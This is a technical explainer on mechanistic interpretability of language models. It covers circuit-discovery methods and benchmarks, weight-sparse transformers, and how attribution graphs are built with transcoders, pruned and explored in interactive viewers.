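Even exact patching can miss important parts if it tests them one at a time. Suppose a model's output is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1, but setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0. Someone who tests each input separately and leaves out any that makes no difference will therefore leave out both causes.

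Edge attribution patching also fails here. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a slight change in either input has no effect and both gradients are zero. ACDC does better because it tests each edge with its earlier deletions still in place. After it removes x₁, removing x₂ would drop the output to 0, so it keeps x₂. The resulting diagram reproduces the output but shows only one of the model's two causes, and which one it shows depends only on the order in which the edges were tested. Averaging the gradient as both inputs go from 0 to 1 gives each a score of 0.5, since the sum reaches the cap halfway. This is the only one of these methods that would include both inputs in the diagram.

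When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying. They suspect that dropout is the cause. This training technique randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

Wang and colleagues proposed a test for missing backups, called completeness, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. In the toy example, a circuit that contains only x₁ is incomplete because, with x₁ removed, it gives 0 while the model still gives 1. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the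 original logit difference. Ruling out such failures would require testing every combination, and there are far too many to try.

### Learning which parts to keep

Researchers can also adjust all the parts together instead of testing them in turn. They attach a number between 0 and 1 to each head, MLP or edge. At 1 the part has its ordinary value, at 0 it has the value from the altered prompt, and in between it has a mixture of the two. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, then adjusts these numbers to preserve the output, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. The network's weights stay fixed. The adjusted numbers are called a learned mask.

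A mask can account for how parts combine, but nothing in the penalty favors keeping a backup. Masks are also difficult to train, and each circuit size usually needs a new one. More worryingly, Conmy and colleagues found that an early mask method had some success even on networks whose trained weights they had reset, which suggests it can find circuits that don't exist.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train one ranking of a model's parts for circuits of all sizes. Each part has a score, and each training step draws a random size k. The method adds the same constant to all the scores, chosen so that the mask values, which set how much of each part is kept, add up to k. With three parts scored 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The method runs the partly masked model and adjusts the scores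 to improve the output. After training, the top ten parts form one circuit, the top hundred form a larger circuit that contains it, and so on.

### Which method works best?

The main comparison of these methods is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It uses four open models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

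MIB measures a circuit by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the circuit 2.5, then f is 3/4. MIB computes f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways. The score CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The score CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. CPR favours circuits that do the task well, and CMD favours circuits that behave like the model.

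In 2025, Mueller and colleagues found that gradient attributions and learned masks did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the benchmark later that year, in which entrants got good results by combining several methods and by dropping components whose effect was unstable. Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution then averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and led by at least 46% on every combination of model and task.

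A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits raise the logit difference 5.6 times as far as the full model does. It doesn't mean they are more than five times as faithful, because a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A CPR of 5.6 also implies an average CMD of at least about 4.6, very far from the 0 of an exact match. Arora and colleagues trained the ranking to maximise the logit difference, so parts like the Negative Name Movers presumably come last. The circuits do the task better than the model, and may well not reproduce its mistakes.

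Arora and colleagues point out another flaw in CPR. Half of its weight goes to circuits with more than 50% of the parts, which are too large to read as diagrams, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25 on that half. They propose a different score, compactness, which counts how often the circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka attribution and integrated gradients have similar compactness scores, and which one scores higher depends on the kind of part. This comparison is probably more relevant for someone who wants a diagram of a few dozen boxes, and it shows a much smaller difference between the methods than CPR does. Seth and colleagues add that rankings of methods can reverse with the type of ablation.

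### Training a model that is easier to prune

All these methods analyze a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained transformers to have small circuits. They used a design similar to GPT-2 and trained it on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

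Each box in these diagrams represents something much smaller than a whole attention head: a single neuron, one channel within a head, or one entry that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each line is one nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They used a learned mask to find the smallest circuit that still did each task well, setting everything else to its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that was equally good at predicting code. They were also necessary, since removing them badly damaged the model's performance.

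The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and few circuit diagrams of a language model are as complete. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

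Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the detections over all the preceding text, so a higher average means a more deeply nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the pruned circuit and the full model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which was not guaranteed. I find this more convincing than the circuit's size, because the diagram led to a prediction about inputs outside the task it came from.

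Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

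They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small learned maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two examples in a four-layer model, so it is too early to tell whether bridges would work on a large one.

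### Selected parts still need names

None of these methods reveals what the selected parts mean. ACDC returns a list of edges, such as the one between head 9.9 and the output. The name "Name Mover" came from people who looked at where that head attends and tested what it copies. Gao and colleagues spent about a working day on each of the three circuits they explained, though these were among the simplest. A viewer can speed up this work by showing the examples that activate each box, but someone still has to choose a description and check it.

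In an ordinary language model, the parts that remain after pruning are often whole MLPs, each with thousands of neurons. Knowing that an MLP matters for a task doesn't show what it computed. Models in which most weights are zero may be easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

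## How does an attribution graph trace one output of a language model?

An attribution graph shows how a language model arrived at one next token. Many of the diagrams in the previous section treat an MLP as a single box, while an attribution graph breaks it into features. Researchers replace the MLP's neurons with learned features, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues published the best-known version of the method in March 2025. It builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, in which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced circuits through transcoders a year earlier.

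An 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this output has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed into features that promote its first letter, and these feed into a feature that promotes "DAG".

### Putting a transcoder in place of an MLP

An MLP is hard to trace through because the effect of one input on the result depends on all the others. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature through an MLP. Patching can confirm this on one input text, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is active on other texts without activating the later one.

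A transcoder is a wider MLP that learns to imitate the original while keeping most of its own units at zero. It receives the same input x as the MLP and computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + d

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in E, its encoder vector, determines how active it is on a given input. The feature adds its column in D, its decoder vector, to the output, scaled by its activation. The terms b and d are the same for every input. Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the MLP's real output, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

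A sparse autoencoder has the same parts as a transcoder but learns to reproduce its own input. It therefore describes what the model represents at one point, while a transcoder describes what the MLP does with that representation. To test whether transcoder features are harder to understand, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which kind each one was. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

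With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. For example, if the activation is 3, the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (0.5, 1), then the dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 and the effect is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The dot product is the same for every input, so the effect varies only with the activation.

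The same calculation works for embeddings, the numbers each token starts with. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the best-matching tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, Dunefsky and colleagues could tell that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at any text that activates it.

### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP of that layer and of every later one. At layer l, the features' activations are

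aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

and the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output is

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that outputs zero below a threshold and leaves higher values unchanged. An ordinary per-layer transcoder would have only the last term of the sum.

Training minimises two losses together. The first is the reconstruction error, which adds up ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² over all layers, where yₗ is the real output of the MLP. The second is the sparsity penalty

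λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

in which i runs over all the features and Dᵢ is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The settings λ and c control how strong the penalty is and how soon it levels off. The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens out near 1. It gives 0.76 for an input of 1, 0.995 for 3, and practically 1 for 6. A strongly active feature therefore costs about the same whether its activation is 3 or 6, and the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The factor ‖Dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, closes a loophole. Without it, the transcoder could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave its output unchanged.

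The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its error is 21.7%.

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for one with 2 million features on a 2-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on a 9-billion-parameter model. Academic groups can train smaller ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes open software that trained about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s.

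### A copy that is exact on one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP replaced by the transcoder's estimate. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the 18-layer model predicted the right token with a probability below 80%, which excludes the easiest cases. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so the errors build up.

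A copy that disagrees with the model on half the prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's estimate, and add that difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. Attention patterns are the share of attention each head gives to each position, and normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it.

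The local replacement model is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce an exact match, because the recorded differences would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

### Why freezing makes the effects add up

Suppose an attention head gives 0.75 of its attention to a position with value 4 and 0.25 to one with value 10. Its output is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. If the shares are frozen, raising the first value by 2 raises the output by 1.5, and raising it by 4 raises the output by 3. In the original model, the change might also shift attention toward the first position. If a rise of 2 moved the shares to 0.9 and 0.1, the output would be 6.4, a rise of 0.9, and no simple rule would give the effect of a rise of 4.

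Normalisation is also nonlinear, because it divides by a number that depends on the input. With both frozen, a feature's output directly reaches later features only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's own JumpReLU. A feature's preactivation, its value before that step, is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes.

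This avoids a problem with splitting credit, because each term's contribution to a plain sum is the term itself. In the example min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the previous section, the two inputs' scores depended on the method used, and no method was obviously right.

The graph can show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. For example, the word "National" has very little influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. A newer method from the group OpenMOSS adds nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, can display these nodes.

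### What the nodes and lines stand for

An attribution graph has four kinds of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Lines in | Lines out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one token in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of a possible next token | Yes | No |

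A feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes, since it may do different things in each place. The line from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. It is "virtual" because the model has no single connection with this weight. For two features, it is a sum over all the layers the source writes to before the target reads:

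w(s→t) = Σₗ Dₛ→ₗ · Jₗ · Eₜ

Here Dₛ→ₗ is what the source writes at layer l per unit of activation, and Eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix Jₗ maps a change in the stream at layer l and the source's position to the resulting change at the target in the frozen model. Suppose the source writes to three layers, and the products for those layers are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The virtual weight is their sum, 0.7. If the source's activation is 2, the line has weight 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

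When both features are at the same position, part of the virtual weight comes from the residual stream alone and is the same on every prompt. The rest passes through attention heads and depends on where they attended. If the target is at a later position, all of the weight passes through heads. The line covers only direct effects, so an effect that passes through a third feature appears as a path of two lines.

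A line's weight can be negative. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. In the graph, one group of features about basketball has positive lines to the "basketball" logit and negative lines to the "football" logit.

The software finds the lines into a target node by running one backward pass from it through the frozen model, which gives the contribution of every earlier node. Each target needs its own pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, the software can start from the output and trace only the features that matter most.

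### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines, so most of the graph must be removed before anyone can read it. Ameisen and colleagues first remove the nodes that influence the output least, then the lines that influence it least.

1. They replace every line's weight with its absolute value, so that a strong negative line counts as much as a strong positive one.
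2. For each node, they divide the incoming weights by their total, so that they add up to 1. A line then shows what share of the target's input it supplies. The table of these shares is the matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. They add up the influence of one node on another over all paths between them. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. The matrix A contains the paths of one line, A² those of two lines, and so on, so the total is

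B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends because lines only run forwards, so no path can go round in a circle.

4. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output. If the graph has several output nodes, each counts in proportion to its token's probability. They keep nodes from the top of the list for as long as their combined influence is at most 80% of the total.
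5. They recompute the shares for the smaller graph and score each line by its share times the influence of the node it leads to. They keep the strongest lines, up to about 98% of the total score.

These defaults typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the lines. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, and chose them by hand to make the graphs readable without losing important paths. In the graph for another made-up acronym, the International Advanced Security Group, a node threshold of 70% left 27 nodes, compared with 55 at 80%, 137 at 90% and 236 at 95%.

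### A small graph worked through

Take a graph with two tokens, A and B, two features, F1 and F2, an error node and one output. The lines have these weights before pruning:

| From | To | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Output | +6 | 0.6 |
| F2 | Output | −2 | 0.2 |
| Error | Output | +2 | 0.2 |
| A | F1 | +3 | 0.75 |
| B | F1 | +1 | 0.25 |
| B | F2 | +4 | 1 |

The output is 6 − 2 + 2 = 6, and the absolute values add up to 10, which gives the shares in the first three rows.

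F1, F2 and the error node feed the output directly, so their influences are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Token A acts only through F1, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Token B acts through both features, so its influence is 0.25 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.35.

The influences add up to 1.8. Starting with the largest, F1 makes up 33% of this total, F1 and A together 58%, and F1, A and B 78%. Adding either F2 or the error node would bring the share to 89%, which is over the 80% threshold, so the pruned graph contains F1, A, B and the output. Three lines are left, and the 98% threshold keeps them all.

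B slightly lowers the output, but the pruned drawing makes it seem to raise it, because the only path left from B runs through F1 and both lines on it are positive. The full graph also has a path from B through F2. F1 turns a preactivation of 4 into a contribution of 6, or 1.5 per unit, so B's 1 unit there adds 1.5 to the output. F2 turns a preactivation of 4 into a contribution of −2, or −0.5 per unit, so B's 4 units there subtract 2. B's net effect is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

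Adding up the remaining lines would not reveal the problem. The only line left into the output has weight 6, the same as the original output, because the −2 from F2 and the +2 from the error node cancelled. A 90% threshold would allow one more node, but F2 and the error node are tied, so whether B's harmful path appeared would depend on how the software breaks ties.

The absolute values in step 1 stop a node's positive and negative effects from cancelling in the ranking. But the ranking doesn't show whether the paths removed based on it would have changed the sign of a node's total effect.

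Nodes with about 80% of the influence may supply less than 80% of the output's input, as in the example. The three nodes that survive have 78% of the summed influence, but F1 supplies only 60% of the output's input. The influence sums to 1.8 instead of 1 because the method counts a token's influence once at the token and again at each feature it passes through. Ameisen and colleagues say that the percentage describes the loss of influence only "very roughly speaking".

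### Shorter paths with cross-layer features

Per-layer transcoders produce the same kind of graph, but with longer paths. Ameisen and colleagues measured the average number of lines in a path from the tokens to the output, giving more weight to influential paths. On a prompt containing an analogy about capital cities, the average was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

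Much of the difference comes from repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made entirely of features for Copenhagen. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replace all of them. The repetition probably keeps older information from fading. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks everything in proportion, so older information gets weaker unless later layers amplify it. A single cross-layer feature can do all of this amplification because it writes to every later MLP.

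The shorter graph is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature would break the chain, but it may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the model's mechanism. An average path of 2.3 lines therefore doesn't mean that the model takes only two or three steps.

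Cross-layer transcoders are also much larger. In the 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP, per-layer transcoders need 17 decoder matrices and a cross-layer transcoder needs 153. But with the same training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found the cross-layer version better on some measures and about equal on others, because it needs fewer features. They still consider per-layer transcoders a reasonable choice for groups that find them easier to train. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and Decode have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

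### Graphs made of neurons

An attribution graph doesn't need a transcoder, since the neurons of the MLP can serve as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with two kinds of transcoder, and both kinds did substantially better than the neurons. But the team first set every neuron below a certain activation to zero, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues, in their 2026 work on neuron circuits, object that the obvious baseline would be to run the same tracing method on all the neurons, unmodified.

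They built such a method for Llama 3.1 8B. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they freeze attention patterns and normalisation denominators. They don't use a transcoder to bypass the nonlinear function inside the MLP, so they have to handle that function too. In Llama it is SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. They freeze that number at its value on the prompt, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant.

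Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, and multiplying each number by its gradient would count their effect twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but each number times its gradient is also 12 (3 × 4 and 4 × 3), which adds up to 24. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient, so that each number gets 6 and the total is 12.

Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of neurons for subject–verb agreement are as sparse as circuits of learned features depends partly on what counts as a neuron. Previous comparisons used an MLP's outputs to the residual stream, and circuits made of these were about 100 times larger than circuits made of the activations inside the MLP. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each inner activation separately, which favors keeping those activations distinct.

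Arora and colleagues did not test cross-layer transcoders on this task, so the finding doesn't show that neurons are as good as transcoders. Subject–verb agreement is also a simple task with two possible answers.

For a closer comparison, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that researchers at Anthropic had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. They kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined value of the five highest logits, which gave a circuit of 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories in Anthropic's graph, which they call striking because the model and the kind of node were both different. The match is less striking because they knew those categories when they picked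 the 23 neurons. The other 234 also passed the threshold, but the diagram doesn't show what they do.

A graph of neurons has no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the model itself and don't have to be reconstructed. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw graphs with only tokens, neurons and logits, and use software to group and describe the neurons. They also ran their method on Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, without having to train a transcoder for it. But the frozen multipliers are specific to the prompt, so a neuron graph has no fixed number like the 2.5 in the transcoder example.

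### Tracing an image generator

The method also works on some models that produce images. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied it to FLUX.1, which turns random noise into a picture over several denoising steps. FLUX.1 is a transformer with one residual stream for the text of the prompt and another for the image, and the two exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder for each layer and stream. They also gave each transcoder the denoising step number as an input, because without it the text transcoders made twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

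For a picture, each graph traces one feature, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, at one position and one denoising step, because there is no single next token to explain. The image stream has 1,024 positions, and a typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. Mazur and colleagues merge the nodes of the same feature at different positions, which reduces the number to around 1,000 but can hide effects that cancel between positions. They then prune with the same thresholds of 80% and 98%, but keep all the error nodes. Roughly 400 nodes remain, still too many to read as a drawing.

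The researchers inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. In one test, they tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. People compared the images without knowing which ones had been altered. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features that were merely active at the same time as the target. The graphs cover only the first 16 of the model's 57 layers, so they can't show how the later layers turn these features into the final picture.

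## How does a reader work with an interactive diagram?

A pruned attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines. That is too much to take in at once, so researchers explore the graph in an interactive viewer and then draw a much smaller diagram of what they found. Ameisen and colleagues published their viewer along with their graphs in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public software library, circuit-tracer, that generates graphs for open models, and a version of the viewer on the Neuronpedia website that anyone can use without writing code.

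### Choosing a target and thresholds

An attribution graph explains one next token, so it helps to choose a prompt where the interesting part of the answer is a single token. "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" works well because Anthropic's 18-layer model completes it with "DAG" in one token. The token is actually "dag", because the model's tokeniser marks capitals with a special Caps Lock token and then uses lowercase letters. Anthropic has not released this model, so readers can explore its published graph but need an open model to try their own prompts.

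The user also decides which output to trace. By default, the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, with a maximum of ten tokens. If the top four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 8% and 4%, it traces all four, because the first three add up to only 93%. Ameisen and colleagues traced only one output, "DAG".

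The target can also be the difference between two logits. In the Michael Jordan graph from the previous section, some features promote sports in general, so they raise the logits of both "basketball" and "football". If such a feature adds 2 to each, its line to "basketball" has weight 2, but its contribution to the difference is 0. A graph of the difference would therefore show less about why the answer was a sport and more about why it was basketball rather than football.

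Finally, the user sets the two pruning thresholds or keeps the defaults. The user can also filter the graph further in the viewer.

### Following the lines back from "DAG"

The diagram shows each node above the token where it is active, with early layers at the bottom and the output at the top. Clicking on a node opens separate lists of the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. If the node is a feature, another pane shows texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses most.

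To choose the texts, software runs the model on a large dataset, finds the places where the feature is active, and sorts them into bands by activation strength. It then picks texts at random from each band. The strongest band is usually the most informative.

In the acronym graph, a reader can start at "DAG" and click backwards. Some features in late layers promote the token "DAG" itself, and Ameisen and colleagues label these "say DAG". Behind them are features that promote a letter in a particular place, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Another click back leads to features that respond to the words themselves. The main paths are:

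- "Digital" → "say D_" → "say DAG" → DAG
- "Analytics" → "say _A" → "say DAG" → DAG
- "Group" → features for a G in third place → "say DAG" → DAG

The word features are above their own words, and the "say" features are above the last token of the prompt, so attention heads must have moved the information from those words to the last token.

Each group of word features also has a direct line to the output. This line passes through attention heads but no further features. These paths explain which letters come next, but not why the model writes an acronym at all, or why it doesn't start again with N. Ameisen and colleagues found features for being "in an acronym" and for following an N at the start of one, and both have positive lines to the output.

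Features near the two ends of the graph are the easiest to name. Many features in early layers respond to one word or a few related words, and many in late layers promote one token or a few related tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so a reader may have to look at their example texts, the tokens they promote and their connections before choosing a name. When the reader hovers over a feature, Neuronpedia also shows a short label written by a language model, though the label can be wrong.

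### Pinning nodes and grouping them

Readers can pin important nodes, which copies them and the lines between them to a separate pane. To pin a node, the reader clicks it while holding Ctrl or Cmd, according to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. To combine nodes into a supernode, the reader holds G and clicks each one. The reader can then click the label below the group to name it.

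Three features in the acronym graph are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. All three have positive lines to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore grouped them into one supernode called "Digital".

Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes in different ways, depending on what they want to show about the mechanism. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features that promote similar tokens, and sometimes features with similar connections. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to affect each later node in the same direction.

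The condition about direction matters because one arrow between two boxes can't show opposite effects. Suppose two features in a box affect "say D_", one by +3 and the other by −2. The arrow would show only their total effect, +1, and the reader would not see that one of the features suppresses "say D_".

A group can also include features that its name doesn't cover. In the Michael Jordan graph, one supernode combines features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities. It also includes some polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if the role they play on this prompt fits the group. That seems reasonable for explaining one output, but a reader can't assume that every feature in the supernode responds only to Michael Jordan.

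Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still list automating supernodes as an open question, although the ADAG software from the previous section groups neurons automatically.

### From the graph to the published schematic

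Most people see the schematic diagram, in which each supernode is one box. The prompt is at the bottom and "DAG" is at the top. An arrow stands for the direct effect of one supernode on another, or on the output.

The boxes are no longer arranged by token and layer, so a reader can't tell from the schematic alone how many layers separate two boxes. In the versions that show experiments, Ameisen and colleagues say that a box's position does not correspond to a token position unless they note otherwise. Readers can still check which features were combined into a box by hovering over it in the online version.

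The change from graph to schematic is large. Hanna and colleagues' graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" shows how much of the change is manual, because the viewer stores the user's choices in the web address. The address lists 26 pinned nodes. Hanna and colleagues sorted 19 of them into five supernodes: "Texas" (six nodes), "capital" (five), "capital cities / say a capital city" (four), "state" (two), and one for prepositions before place names (two). They left the other seven ungrouped, so the diagram has 12 boxes.

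One feature appears twice in this diagram. At the token "Dallas" it belongs to the "Texas" group, but at the next token, "is", it has its own box. The two appearances are separate nodes in the graph, and the researchers decided whether to put them in the same box.

### Changing a feature and running the model again

A reader can use a schematic to predict what should happen if part of the model changes, then test the prediction with public tools. Neuronpedia had added this kind of test to its graph viewer by August 2025 (Lin 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). The user pins a node or supernode, clicks "Steer", chooses a strength and runs the model again. In the circuit-tracer library, the user specifies the feature, its layer and token position, and the activation it should have.

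In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed every activation in a group, so that a feature with activation 3 was set to −3. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its first letter. The "say DA_" group responded to changes in both "Digital" and "Analytics", as expected if it combines their first letters.

The user also has to choose which layers to change, because a cross-layer feature writes to many of them. Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs in the chosen range of layers fixed, apart from the change itself, so features in that range can't react to it. The "Analytics" features act mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layers 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, changing "Analytics" has less effect on the output because the "say" features can't respond.

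For each group, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the range that suppressed the output most, so their figures show the largest effect among the ranges they tried. By default, the circuit-tracer library uses a different method, iterative patching, so the same change may have a different effect there.

Lin gives an example with Gemma-2-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Suppressing the "capital" supernode in the Dallas graph changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Suppressing "Texas" changed it to "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of New York instead of Texas.

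The user can also add a feature that is not in the graph. When Lin added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In a similar experiment, Hanna and colleagues intervened only in layers 16 to 21, where they multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Sacramento" rose to 30%, while that of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. These are strong interventions, and the user chooses their size, so a published result should always report that size.

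### What position, size and colour mean

Similar-looking shapes mean different things in different viewers. In Neuronpedia's main graph, horizontal position shows the token, vertical position shows the layer, and circles are transcoder features. Newer graphs with attention nodes mark them with triangles, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026). Selecting a triangle shows which pairs of features made the model attend from one token to another. The acronym graph has no attention nodes, so a reader can't see this for "National".

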